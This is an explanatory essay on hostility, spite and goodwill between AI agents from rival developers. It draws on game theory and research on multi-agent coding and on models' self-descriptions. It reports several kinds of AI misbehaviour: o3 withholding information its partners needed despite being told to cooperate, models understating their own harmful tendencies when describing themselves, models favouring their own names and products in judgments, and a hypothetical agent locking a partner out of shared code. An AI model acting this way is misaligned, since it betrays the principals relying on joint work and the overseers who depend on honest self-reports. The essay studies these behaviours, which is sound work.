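# Hostility and Goodwill Between AI Systems, and Their Effect on Cooperation

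## What it means for one AI system to be hostile to another

An AI system is hostile to another if it tends to work against that system because of which system it is or which company made it, more than its own task requires. An AI system has goodwill toward another if it tends to value the other system's success in itself. Both now matter in practice because AI systems from competing developers work on the same code and in the same markets.

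Suppose two programmers owe a customer a piece of software, and each gives half of the job to a coding agent. An agent is a language model that acts through tools (a file editor, a terminal, a browser) over many steps to pursue a goal that someone gave it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. One of these agents runs on a model from OpenAI and the other on a model from Anthropic, a competing company. The two agents are a mixed team, which is a group of agents whose models come from different families or developers. Neither half of the software is useful without the other, so the job is a shared mission, one whose success depends on what both agents do. When the agents finish, the two halves don't work together.

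In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies that use agents and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. But they noted that agents acting for different principals can run into each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The two programmers are in that position.

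### Four explanations for one broken program

If two agents write a program together and it doesn't work, one possible explanation is hostility, meaning that one agent worked against the other because of what the other is. For example, it might have found that its partner runs on a competitor's model, and then deleted the partner's code or kept quiet about a bug in the partner's half. Three other explanations for the broken program don't involve hostility.

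An agent may simply distrust its partner. Trust, in the sense that matters here, is the probability an agent assigns to the other party's cooperating. An agent with little trust may have nothing against its partner, but it expects nothing good either, so it rewrites the partner's module or refuses to build on an interface it can't check. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a case from the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents on models from several developers share a chat and a set of goals. In one game a secret roll of a die made some agents saboteurs for the day, with orders to slip a reference to an egg into the common code. The agent on a DeepSeek model looked at some badly indented code by GPT-5, read the irregular spacing as a string of Es and Gs, and treated the string as a possible hidden egg signature. There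 was no pattern in the spacing. The group voted GPT-5 out anyway. The rules of the game are enough to explain the suspicion, since any agent might have been a saboteur that day. (This is a field observation with no comparison group, so it can't show whether the name "GPT-5" made things worse.)

The principals may also have given conflicting instructions. For example, one programmer might tell her agent to keep every login record for a year, while another tells his to store none. If both agents obey, they will undo each other's work, which can look like mutual hostility from the outside.

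Agents can also fail to cooperate simply because they are unable to coordinate, and this explanation has by far the best evidence. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add its own feature to a shared codebase. The features were compatible but touched overlapping code, and the agents could message each other freely. Pairs running GPT-5 and pairs running Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features alone. The researchers reviewed 50 failed runs and found that in 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The rest involved unanswered questions and similar communication breakdowns.

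Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, came closer to the case of the two programmers, because their agents had separate principals and at first didn't know about each other. In the harder half of the tasks, the two requests conflicted in the same stretch of code, although the researchers had checked that some solution satisfied both. One agent on Claude Opus 4.8 that saw both requests succeeded 62% of the time, while two agents on the same model, each with one request, succeeded 16% of the time. Letting the two agents message each other barely helped, raising their success rate to 20%, partly because about a third of the messages went unread. When the single agent could debug against the actual tests, it succeeded 98% of the time, which suggests that the agents could mostly do the coding. The pair succeeded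 only 38% of the time when each agent could debug against the tests for its own request. Six other combinations of model and software showed the same gap between one agent and two.

The researchers picked these tasks because they demand coordination, so the figures don't show how often ordinary shared work goes wrong. As a baseline, two copies of one model, with no rival involved, failed about five times in six. A mixed team's failure on such a task is therefore almost no evidence of hostility.

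Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing the set-up. If the agents are unable to coordinate, one agent given both halves of the job should do much better. If their instructions conflict, the fighting should stop once their principals resolve the conflict. If the agent is hostile to its partner, hiding the partner's identity should remove the hostility. But hiding it could also remove distrust, because an agent may expect worse work from a competitor's model without wishing it any harm. To tell hostility from distrust, an experimenter has to leave the partner's name visible and make its good conduct certain. If the agent still works against its partner, distrust can't explain the behavior.

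### Why a model's word is weak evidence

Asking either agent in the example whether it is hostile to its partner would take much less effort, but the answer would probably be weak evidence. Either agent would very likely say that it bears its partner no ill will. That answer is useful only if a hostile model would be less likely to give it, and the research on self-description gives little reason to think it would be.

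In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of tests to measure how often language models behaved in certain ways, such as caving in to a user's pushback or lying under pressure. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The predictions had almost no correlation with the models' conduct (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). One model, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time on every subject, regardless of what it actually did. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own conduct about as well (0.28). The models had a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, but no special knowledge of themselves. For harmful conduct, the errors also favored the models, which put their own rates about 15 percentage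 points below those they gave for AI agents in general. The same bias would lead a model to understate its ill will toward another AI system.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reached a similar result. The study used 300 questionnaire items about habits peculiar to language models, such as needless refusals and unasked-for disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers. The models' answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with 151 human raters' judgments of the same models' actual writing was only 0.09. Wordiness was a partial exception. On caution, the trait that the raters judged most reliably, the correlation was slightly negative. Relying on another model's judgment is also unsafe. On one of the five traits, the self-descriptions agreed with ratings by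 AI judges (0.53) far more than with ratings by people (0.18), though that difference rests on a single statistical test.

In earlier work, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that self-reported personality traits rarely carried over into behaviour, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the matching behaviour. None of these studies asked a model how it feels about a competitor, so extending their findings from caution or flattery to hostility is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Hostility is also a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way, and if models describe their other dispositions this badly, there is no obvious reason to expect them to describe this one better.

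### Conduct that would count

An agent shows hostility most clearly when it gives up something of its own to harm another. Economists test for this in people with the money-burning game. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used a version in which human participants received 40 pence that they could spend to reduce someone else's bonus. In some cases, that other person had relied on a language model to do a task. Nobody gained from the reduction, so self-interest can't explain a participant's choice to make it.

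In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language model agents contributed to a common pot and could then pay to fine one another. Agents on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to fine larger contributors, while agents on a 32-billion-parameter model tended to fine smaller contributors. Fining larger contributors looks like malice, but it wasn't revenge, since the fines an agent received in one round had almost no bearing on the fines it dealt in the next. Because the targets differed in their contributions, the results leave open whether any of these agents would single out a competitor's model. The pattern also changed with model size in no clear order.

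In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want. They distinguish it from punishment that serves a further purpose, such as deterring future offences. A fine for shirking may be punishment of this kind. They count a desire for revenge as spite, as well as a wish to harm members of a particular group, which is the closest of these to hostility between rival systems.

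Withholding help is weaker evidence of hostility, and an experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) shows why. Ten agents each held pieces of information that the others needed. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept its copy, and every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Groups of agents running on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached 17% of the possible output. To find out whether o3 was unable or unwilling to do the job, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 groups reached 95%. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, they reached 15%. So o3 was withholding information its partners needed, even though it gained nothing by doing so and had been told to cooperate.

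All ten agents were o3, so their withholding could not have been hostility toward a rival model. The notes o3 wrote before each move repeatedly mentioned leverage and bargaining chips, and a small bonus for each piece sent nearly tripled the group's output. This fits a misplaced habit of haggling better than it fits malice. Withholding would suggest hostility if an agent withheld more from a competitor's model than from a copy of its own model under the same conditions.

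The same comparison can provide two other kinds of evidence of hostility. An agent may reject a correct answer labeled with a competitor's name but accept the identical answer from an unnamed partner. It may also refuse a job with one partner that it accepts with another. Neither behavior alone establishes hostility, because both could come from distrust, and a refusal could also come from an instruction.

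A single incident is even weaker evidence of hostility. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents take turns on the same code and see who had changed what, the share of handovers in which the second agent erased much of the first one's work doubled, from 15% to 30%. But the transcripts suggest that the second agent often did this without hostility. It compared its predecessor's edits with its own instructions, took the edits for failed attempts at the same job, and replaced them.

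The terms "hostile" and "well-disposed" describe behaviour of these kinds. Reid and colleagues likewise use words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" to describe a pattern of conduct and its effects, without implying human-like intent. Evidence about conduct doesn't show whether an AI system feels anything toward another.

### Two games

Much of the research on cooperation uses small games in which two players each make one choice and receive points. The points stand for whatever each agent is trying to achieve for its principal. The tables below show the two games that matter most, with agent A's payoff first in each cell and agent B's second.

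In a prisoner's dilemma between two coding agents, each could spend its limited computing time on tests that both halves of the software need (cooperate) or on polishing its own half (defect).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A scores higher by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so two agents that care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each.

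That outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Yet both agents would prefer 3 each. An outcome is a Pareto optimum when no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Every outcome in this game except mutual defection is a Pareto optimum. Even the two lopsided outcomes qualify, since any move away from 5 and 0 would leave the agent with 5 worse off, so a Pareto optimum can be unfair.

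All this holds for a single round. When the same players meet repeatedly, an agent can respond to a defection in a later round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two competitions for strategies in the repeated game, the most famous of their kind according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. They identified tit for tat as a good strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

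For the stag hunt, suppose both halves of the software could move to a better data format, but the change helps only if both agents make it. An agent that keeps the old format gets a decent result whatever its partner does, while an agent that switches alone ends up with code that doesn't work with the other half.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
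| **A does not** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here A's best choice depends on what B does. A gets 3 by staying out whatever B does, while cooperating gets it 4 if B cooperates too and 0 if B doesn't. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which the players don't randomise, one where both cooperate and one where neither does. Only mutual cooperation is a Pareto optimum, because every other outcome leaves both agents with less than 4. Two agents that both prefer mutual cooperation can still end up with 3 each if each doubts that the other will cooperate.

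So cooperation can fail in both games without ill will, through self-interest in the prisoner's dilemma and through distrust in the stag hunt. But a refusal to cooperate can reveal more in the stag hunt. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma always earns an agent more, so it never proves hostility. In the stag hunt, an agent that stays out even though it is certain its partner will cooperate gets 3 points instead of 4 and leaves its partner with 0 instead of 4, so neither self-interest nor distrust explains its refusal.

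## How goodwill, spite and trust change the choice to cooperate

The goodwill weight, *a*, is how much an agent values one unit of another party's payoff relative to one unit of its own. An agent with weight *a* picks the action that gives the largest value of

own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff.

With *a* = 0, the agent cares only about its own points. With *a* = 0.2, it would give up one point to bring its partner more than five. A negative weight represents spite, so with *a* = −0.2 the agent would give up one point to make its partner lose more than five.

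Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, uses this formula and notes that Edgeworth called the weight the "coefficient of effective sympathy" in 1881. Biologists apply the same sum to relatives, with a weight of 0.5 for full siblings. The formula assumes that both payoffs are in the same units, which is easy to arrange in a game with points but harder when one agent is saving its principal money and the other is saving its principal time.

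### Goodwill and trust in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt over the data format, both agents get 4 if both switch, an agent that keeps the old format gets 3, and an agent that switches alone gets 0. Let *p* be agent A's trust that B will switch. A then values its options as follows:

- Switching is worth 4 + 4*a* if B switches too, and 3*a* if B doesn't.
- Staying out is worth 3 if B switches, and 3 + 3*a* if B doesn't.

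When B stays out, it gets 3 regardless of what A does, so the 3*a* appears in both options and cancels. A does better by switching when *p*(4 + 4*a*) > 3, which is the same as

*p* > 0.75 / (1 + *a*).

An agent that cares only about its own points therefore switches if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to switch. Slight goodwill (*a* = 0.2) lowers this threshold to 62.5%, and slight spite (*a* = −0.2) raises it to about 94%. If A thinks the chance is 85%, it switches when it is indifferent to B. With slight spite, it stays out, even though switching would earn it 3.4 points on average instead of 3.

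Below *a* = −0.25, no amount of trust is enough to make A switch. With *a* = −0.3, mutual switching is worth 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 to A, while staying out when B switches is worth 3. So A stays out even when it is certain that B will switch, although it gets one point less than it would by switching.

The condition for switching can also be written as *p* × (1 + *a*) > 0.75, so more trust can make up for less goodwill, and vice versa. A drop in goodwill from 0 to −0.2 has the same effect as cutting trust by a fifth.

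Goodwill can't replace trust entirely, though. An agent that values B's points as much as its own (*a* = 1) still needs trust of 0.375 to cooperate. If B learns that A is hostile, with a weight below −0.25, B will expect A to stay out and will stay out too, however much goodwill it has toward A, so both will remain on the old format.

Mild hostility has the most effect when the gain from cooperating is small compared with what an agent risks by trying. If the new format were worth 10 points to each agent instead of 4, the bar would be 0.30 for an indifferent agent and 0.375 for an agent with *a* = −0.2. Only a weight below −0.7 would rule out cooperation.

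Milchtaich shows that two players who care about each other can both end up with less than two selfish ones, even in a symmetric game. For example, the stag hunt has equilibria in which both agents switch or both stay out, and a third in which each agent switches with the probability that leaves the other indifferent. That probability is 0.75 for two selfish agents and 0.625 for two agents with *a* = 0.2. The friendlier pair switches less often, and its average payoff is about 2.7 instead of 3. But this third equilibrium is unstable, because a slight rise in either agent's trust would lead that agent to always switch. Milchtaich proves that when players' strategies in a symmetric game are stable, a gradual increase in goodwill never lowers their payoffs.

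### Goodwill in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma over computing time, if B cooperates, A loses 2 points by cooperating (3 instead of 5) and B gains 3 (3 instead of 0). Cooperating is then A's best reply only if 3*a* > 2, which means *a* must be above 2/3.

If B defects, A's cooperation costs A only 1 point and brings B 4, so a weight above 1/4 is enough. This has a strange consequence for weights between 1/4 and 2/3: the agent would help a partner that defects, and defect against a partner that cooperates. More trust then makes it less likely to cooperate, which is the reverse of the stag hunt. (The oddity comes from these particular payoffs. If helping cost the same and brought the same benefit whatever the partner did, both thresholds would be equal.)

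| Goodwill weight | Trust needed in the stag hunt | Best reply to a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma | Best reply to a defector in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | no amount is enough | defect | defect |
| −0.2 | 0.94 | defect | defect |
| 0 | 0.75 | defect | defect |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | defect | defect |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | defect | cooperate |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | cooperate | cooperate |

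Hostility makes no difference to an agent's choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that is indifferent to its partner already defects. Removing all spite from two hostile agents would still leave both defecting, unless penalties or the prospect of later rounds changed the payoffs. Mild hostility therefore does the most harm where cooperating is already in both agents' interest but carries a risk. This plausibly describes much shared work, such as adopting a common interface or building on a partner's unfinished code.

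### Attitudes that respond to attitudes

The calculations above give each agent a fixed weight. But people's attitudes toward others also depend on how they think those others treat them, and Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, built this into the formula. In his version, the weight that agent *i* puts on agent *j*'s payoff is

(aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ).

Here aᵢ is *i*'s underlying attitude, between −1 and 1, and aⱼ is the attitude *i* believes *j* has. λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how strongly *i* responds to *j*'s attitude.

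For example, suppose a friendly agent with an attitude of 0.2 meets a hostile one with an attitude of −0.6, and λ is 0.5. The friendly agent's weight becomes (0.2 − 0.3) / 1.5, or about −0.07, so it turns slightly hostile. In the stag hunt, it then needs trust of about 0.80 instead of 0.625. The hostile agent softens from −0.6 to about −0.33, but that is below −0.25, so it still never switches.

The calculation uses only *i*'s belief about *j*, so a mistaken belief has the same effect as a correct one. If the friendly agent believes a neutral partner is at −0.6, the friendly agent's weight still falls to −0.07. It may then refuse to cooperate, and the partner may take the refusal as a sign of spite and respond in kind.

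Levine needed λ because a fixed weight couldn't explain how people play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player demands a share of $10. The other player either accepts what is left or rejects the deal, in which case both get nothing. Levine pooled 130 final-round games that other researchers had run in four countries. Responders accepted every demand of about $5, 82% of demands around $6, and 65% of demands around $7 or more. With a fixed weight, a responder who is indifferent between accepting $3 of the $10 and rejecting the deal must have a weight of −3/7, or about −0.43. The proposers came from the same population, and a proposer with that weight would do better by demanding $7 than $6. Yet about half of the proposers demanded around $6.

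The puzzle disappears if people respond to each other's attitudes. A demand for $7 is a sign of spite, so someone who is only mildly spiteful in general may reject it. Several values of λ fit the data, and Levine chose 0.45 somewhat arbitrarily. He estimated that 20% of people are strongly spiteful (with an attitude of −0.9), 52% are mildly spiteful (−0.22) and 28% are altruistic (0.29). Even the altruists fall far short of the weight of 2/3 needed to cooperate with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma above.

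Levine estimated the altruists' figure from the last move of another experiment, the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to grab most of a pot of money or to pass, which doubles it. Levine then tested the whole set of numbers on the game's earlier moves. If the theory were right, players would have lost about 1.5 cents each per game by not making their best choices, compared with 14.5 cents if everyone were selfish. The estimates were a worse fit for a third kind of game, in which people contribute to a common pool. The theory predicts that each person gives everything or nothing, but most contributors gave only part of what they had.

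Attitudes made no difference in a market game where nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each. The price rose to $9.95 or $10 in every session, as it would among selfish players. A buyer who bid low out of spite couldn't stop the sale, because another buyer would take the object at nearly the same price. The same reasoning suggests that a hostile agent can do little harm in a market with many competitors, but much more to a partner that depends on it alone.

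Taken literally, Levine's numbers mean that 72% of people would pay something to make a random stranger poorer. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the weights also reflect other motives, such as a sense of fairness. Levine left fairness out on purpose, because no single definition of a fair outcome applies to every game. His players were anonymous, so he could reasonably give each person one attitude toward everybody. Describing an agent that is hostile only to a particular competitor's models would require a separate weight for each kind of partner.

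### Why capable agents might still fight

Refusing to cooperate wastes less than an open fight, in which each side spends resources on damaging the other. Capable agents should be able to foresee this waste and settle instead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states don't always settle. In his example, two parties can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

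Fearon argued that rational parties might still fight because of private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and each can gain by exaggerating them. If both sides were sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Talking might not help, because neither side has much reason to believe the other.

Rational parties might also fight because they can't commit to a deal. Suppose agent B is about to receive administrator rights over the shared code. Agent A might lock B out today, even though both would prefer to share the code, because B can't guarantee that it won't lock A out tomorrow. Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but he found this explanation less convincing, since the parties can usually compensate each other or take turns.

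He makes an exception for parties that enjoy fighting for its own sake. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider this exception for AGIs, hypothetical AI systems with general abilities at least as good as a person's. They think it quite unlikely that an AI system would be so spiteful that, by its own standards, it would lose nothing by fighting. But they argue that milder spite makes the other causes of conflict worse, because it shrinks the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

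Adding the goodwill weight *a* to Fearon's example shows roughly how large this effect is. An agent accepts a share of *x* dollars only if *x* + *a*(100 − *x*) is greater than the value of fighting, which is 30 + 30*a*. With *a* = −0.2, the smallest share it will accept rises from $30 to about $37. Two such agents can still settle, but only on splits that give each between about $37 and $63.

Now suppose each agent also believes it has a 65% chance of winning. Two indifferent agents would each accept no less than $45, so they could still make a deal. Two agents with *a* = −0.2 would each demand at least about $52, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Neither the overconfidence nor the spite would have caused this fight alone.

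Clifton and colleagues add another cause, miscoordination. Each agent may commit to a minimum demand before it knows what the other will demand, and the two demands may be incompatible. This can happen even if neither agent is spiteful.

Clifton and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that more capable agents would solve all these problems. Such agents could let a counterpart inspect copies of them to prove what they intend, or jointly build a successor that carries out a treaty, but they might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can do either. An agent that takes the time to make itself transparent might also fall behind one that doesn't. And a greater ability to make commitments could backfire, since an agent whose threats are more credible may be bolder about making them. These arguments concern future systems and are not backed by experiments, so they show how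 capable agents could come to fight but not how often they would.

### When visible spite pays

Spite can also win an agent a better deal. Suppose B makes A a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in Fearon's example. If B knows that A cares only about money, it can offer just over $30. But if it knows that A's weight is −0.5, it has to offer just over $43, because A would rather fight than accept less. Spite gets A $13 more, but A would have lost money if B had refused to raise its offer, because A really would have fought.

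Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favor spite. Other agents may give way to a spiteful agent because they believe it will accept the losses of a fight, and it then scores higher. Training could also favor spite more directly, because if developers select whichever agent outscores the rest, an agent can win by harming the others. An agent that seeks only to maximise its lead over its partner in effect puts a weight of −1 on its partner's payoff, and it would never cooperate in the stag hunt. An agent could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when doing so hurts them.

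Economists have studied a similar question with models in which selection acts on agents' preferences, which then determine how they act. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, earlier work explains how altruism can persist when each agent's actions benefit the other, and how spite can persist when they harm the other. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov found that spite was stable under a wide range of conditions, but that only selfish preferences were stable when agents lacked full information. An agent's spite doesn't lead others to make it better offers if they can't see that it is spiteful.

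One reply to the case for spite is that other agents may barely react to it. Macé and colleagues considered whether a less spiteful AI system would get worse deals, and expected the effect to be fairly small, because other agents may not know what shapes the system's preferences or may have committed to a policy beforehand. If they react so little to a reduction in spite, they should react equally little to an increase. Announcing its spite wouldn't help an agent either, because any selfish agent would gain by saying the same thing if others believed it, which gives others little reason to believe it.

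Visible spite also has a downside outside bargaining. If B can see that A's weight is −0.5, B will refuse to join A in a stag hunt, and both will lose the gains from working together. In bargaining, if B is visibly spiteful too, both will hold out for more and have less room to settle. So spite seems most likely to help an agent in a one-off negotiation over a fixed sum, with a partner that can see the spite and isn't spiteful itself, which is very different from having to finish a program together.

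### Whether a language model has a goodwill weight

Levine's theory assumes that the mix of attitudes in a population stays the same from one game to the next, which let him use the ultimatum game to predict play in the centipede game. But a language model may have no stable attitude. Its choice may change if someone rewords the instructions, calls the partner an "opponent" instead of a "colleague", or replaces points with dollars. If a model acts as though *a* were 0.3 under one wording and −0.1 under another, neither number describes the model itself.

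A single weight already fits o3's behavior in Yadav and colleagues' experiment poorly. Sending information was free, so any positive weight, however small, should have led an o3 agent to send everything its partners needed. Even with a weight of zero, the small bonus for each piece should have had the same effect. Yet the groups fell far short of full output even with the bonus. But given its habit of haggling, o3 may have wrongly thought it would lose out by sending information. In that case, the experiment gives little evidence about whether its attitude was stable.

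The thresholds still hold despite the objection, because they don't depend on where a weight comes from or how long it lasts. If a change of wording moves an agent's weight from 0 to −0.2, its choice in the stag hunt changes only if its trust is between 0.75 and 0.94. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same shift never changes the choice. But the formula can't predict an agent's choice in a new setting where nobody has measured the weight.

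An experimenter could measure this weight by telling an agent how likely its partner is to cooperate in the stag hunt and varying that probability. If the agent begins to cooperate at a probability of *p*, its weight is 0.75/*p* − 1, so an agent that begins at 0.94 has a weight of about −0.2. This works only if the agent believes the stated probability and understands the payoffs. The experimenter could repeat the test with different wordings, payoffs and partners. The weight would be a disposition of the model if the estimates for each partner stayed close together, and a product of the prompt if they changed with every rewording.

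## How models treat themselves, their makers and their rivals

Language models tend to rate their own writing, their own names and their makers above those of competitors, at least when they know which model they are. If the two programmers' agents, which run on competing models, review each other's half of the software, this bias could lead them to reject good code. But an agent can favor itself without being hostile to anyone else, and it's hard to tell favoritism from hostility when a test makes a model choose between itself and a rival.

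A model may also cooperate more readily with a partner it believes is a copy of itself. This needn't be goodwill, because there is a purely selfish argument for cooperating with a copy.

### A model's own writing

Researchers first noticed this bias when they used language models to grade text. In 2023, Liu, Moosavi and Lin found that models favored their own summaries. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could tell their own text from text by people or other models. Long and Teplica recount in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) that, after further training, the models that recognized their own text better also favored it more, even where human readers would have rated the texts about equally.

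A model may favor its own text without recognizing it as its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model might write in a style it already considers good. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggested that models prefer familiar text, which includes their own. Better quality could also explain some of the preference, but probably not all, because studies that adjusted for quality still found that models favored their own judgments and those of other models from the same family.

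Long and Teplica also mention a study in which Davidson and colleagues showed models several answers to a question, including one of their own, and asked which was theirs. The study found no consistent self-recognition. The models seemed to pick whichever answer they thought best.

If familiarity explains the bias, an agent could rate a competitor's code lower without knowing or caring who wrote it. Hiding the partner's name would then not reduce the bias, because the agent would be reacting to the code itself. The agent should also give lower ratings to code by a person with unusual coding habits.

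### A model's own name

Lehr and colleagues tested names alone, without any text. They gave a model two names, such as "GPT" and "Gemini", and a shuffled list of eight good words (such as "love" and "smart") and eight bad ones (such as "war" and "failure"). The model had to write one of the two names after each word. A score of 100% means the model wrote its own name after every good word and its rival's name after every bad one, and 50% means no preference.

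On the companies' public chat websites, GPT-4o scored 98% against Gemini and 90% against Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93% against GPT and 87% against Claude, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97% against GPT and 93% against Gemini. Each figure comes from 80 runs.

The researchers then repeated GPT-4o's test through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets other software call the model directly, and the preference disappeared. GPT-4o scored 53% against Gemini and 51% against Claude. This is probably because the chat website starts each conversation with a hidden line identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the programming interface doesn't. Without that line, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered Claude 2.0.

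This meant the researchers could give the model an identity by adding one line of instructions, telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT or, falsely, that it was Gemini. They also invented a model called Kingo, from a fictional company, to serve as a rival that no model could have read about. The table shows how often the answers favored the first name in each pair.

| Preference tested | With its real identity | With the rival's identity |
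|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Kingo | 92% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Kingo | 92% | 6% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | 38% | 9% |
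| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Sundar Pichai over Sam Altman | 96% | 95% |

So the preference followed the assigned name. GPT-4o almost always preferred Gemini when given Gemini's identity. The preference also extended to the company behind the name, but much less to its chief executive. Even as ChatGPT, GPT-4o preferred Pichai, who runs Google, to Altman, who runs OpenAI. Lehr and colleagues suggest that each man's fame mattered more here, though changing GPT-4o's identity still affected its answers.

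The same pattern appeared in four more model families. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral all preferred their own names when they had their real identities, although Llama did so only 64% of the time. When given the rival's identity, three of them preferred the rival's name, and DeepSeek's preference for its own name fell from 96% to 61%.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the names with pronouns and gave GPT-4o no identity. It put "I", "me" or "myself" with the good words and "they" or "not me" with the bad ones in 99.9% of its answers. The model seems to start with a link between "me" and "good", which a line such as "You are ChatGPT" then extends to a particular name. Lehr and colleagues think it may have learned this link from human language during training.

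A model told to be ChatGPT might speak well of ChatGPT only because it is playing a part. To test this, the researchers kept the identity line and added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini's answers hardly changed, and GPT-4o's preference for itself over Gemini fell only from 94% to 84%. The researchers conclude that the models weren't playing a role. But the instruction left the role in place, and the models still had to give a name after every word. GPT-4o, which had never refused the original task, refused it 65 times with this instruction and 91 times with a milder version, and refusing was arguably the most neutral answer available.

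The false-identity tests covered only models without step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers asked four reasoning models from 2025 what they were, without giving them any identity, the models named the right family in 314 of 320 answers. Newer models may therefore favor their own names even when nobody has told them who they are, and one false line about their identity may not be enough to change which name they favor.

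### Whether the bias reaches practical judgments

Word associations don't always carry over into decisions. Lehr and colleagues note that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favor men when it selects candidates for them. So they also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three decisions.

In the first case, a marketing firm was considering a job candidate who thought that one AI model would transform life on Earth and that a competing model was overrated. In the second, a software firm was considering a security product built on one model instead of its competitor. In the third, a hospital was considering a medical chatbot built on one model, while a rival product used another. The models rated each on scales from 1 to 7.

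As ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the candidate who admired GPT higher on average than the one who admired Gemini (5.17 against 4.98). As Gemini, it rated the one who admired Gemini higher (5.12 against 5.05). Its ratings of the security product reversed in a similar way. As ChatGPT, it rated the version built on GPT higher (5.74 against 5.62), and as Gemini it rated the version built on Gemini higher (5.88 against 5.60).

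Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. Under its own name, it rated a medical chatbot built on Claude as slightly safer than one built on Gemini (4.10 against 3.96). When it was given Claude's identity, the gap in Claude's favor grew from 0.14 to 0.38.

Across both models, the option that matched the assigned identity scored significantly higher in 20 of 24 comparisons. Most gaps were less than a quarter of a point, but the ratings varied so little that even a small gap was meaningful. With one rating of each option drawn at random, the matching option's would be higher about 66% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed these results.

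A bias of this size could change an agent's decision when two solutions are about equally good, or when a module only just meets the standard for acceptance. It wouldn't make an agent reject excellent code from a competitor's model.

### Favor toward oneself or dislike of rivals

The word test can't separate liking oneself from disliking a rival, because every bad word that a model doesn't give itself has to go to the other name. The task also pushes strongly toward favoring one name, as GPT-4o's answers without an identity show. Its average score was close to 50%, but its scores varied between runs almost as much as possible (a standard deviation of about 0.47, where the maximum is 0.5). In a typical run, then, GPT-4o gave nearly all the good words to one name and nearly all the bad words to the other, and the name it favored changed between runs.

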